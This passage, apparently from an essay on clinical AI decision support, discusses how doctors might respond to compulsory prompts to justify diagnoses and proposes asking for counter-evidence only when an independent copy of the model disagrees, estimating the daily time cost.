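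Little is known about how doctors would respond to any of these demands in everyday practice. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers have mostly studied diagnostic thinking in experiments and simulations. After a few months, doctors might fill in a compulsory box as dismissively as the students who wrote "Not really necessary". Professionals may also dislike such demands, since the veterinary radiologists who had to answer before seeing the AI's output found that output less useful.

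A hospital would therefore do better to ask rarely. The software could ask for the evidence against a diagnosis only when a separate copy of the model, which hasn't seen the doctor's assessment, reaches a different diagnosis. If that happened in one note in five, a doctor who wrote 30 notes a day would get six questions. Answering them at 22 seconds each would take a little over two minutes, though listing the evidence properly would take longer. She would also learn from the question that the software disagrees, so the question would itself be a suggestion, and the hospital would have to test it like any other.
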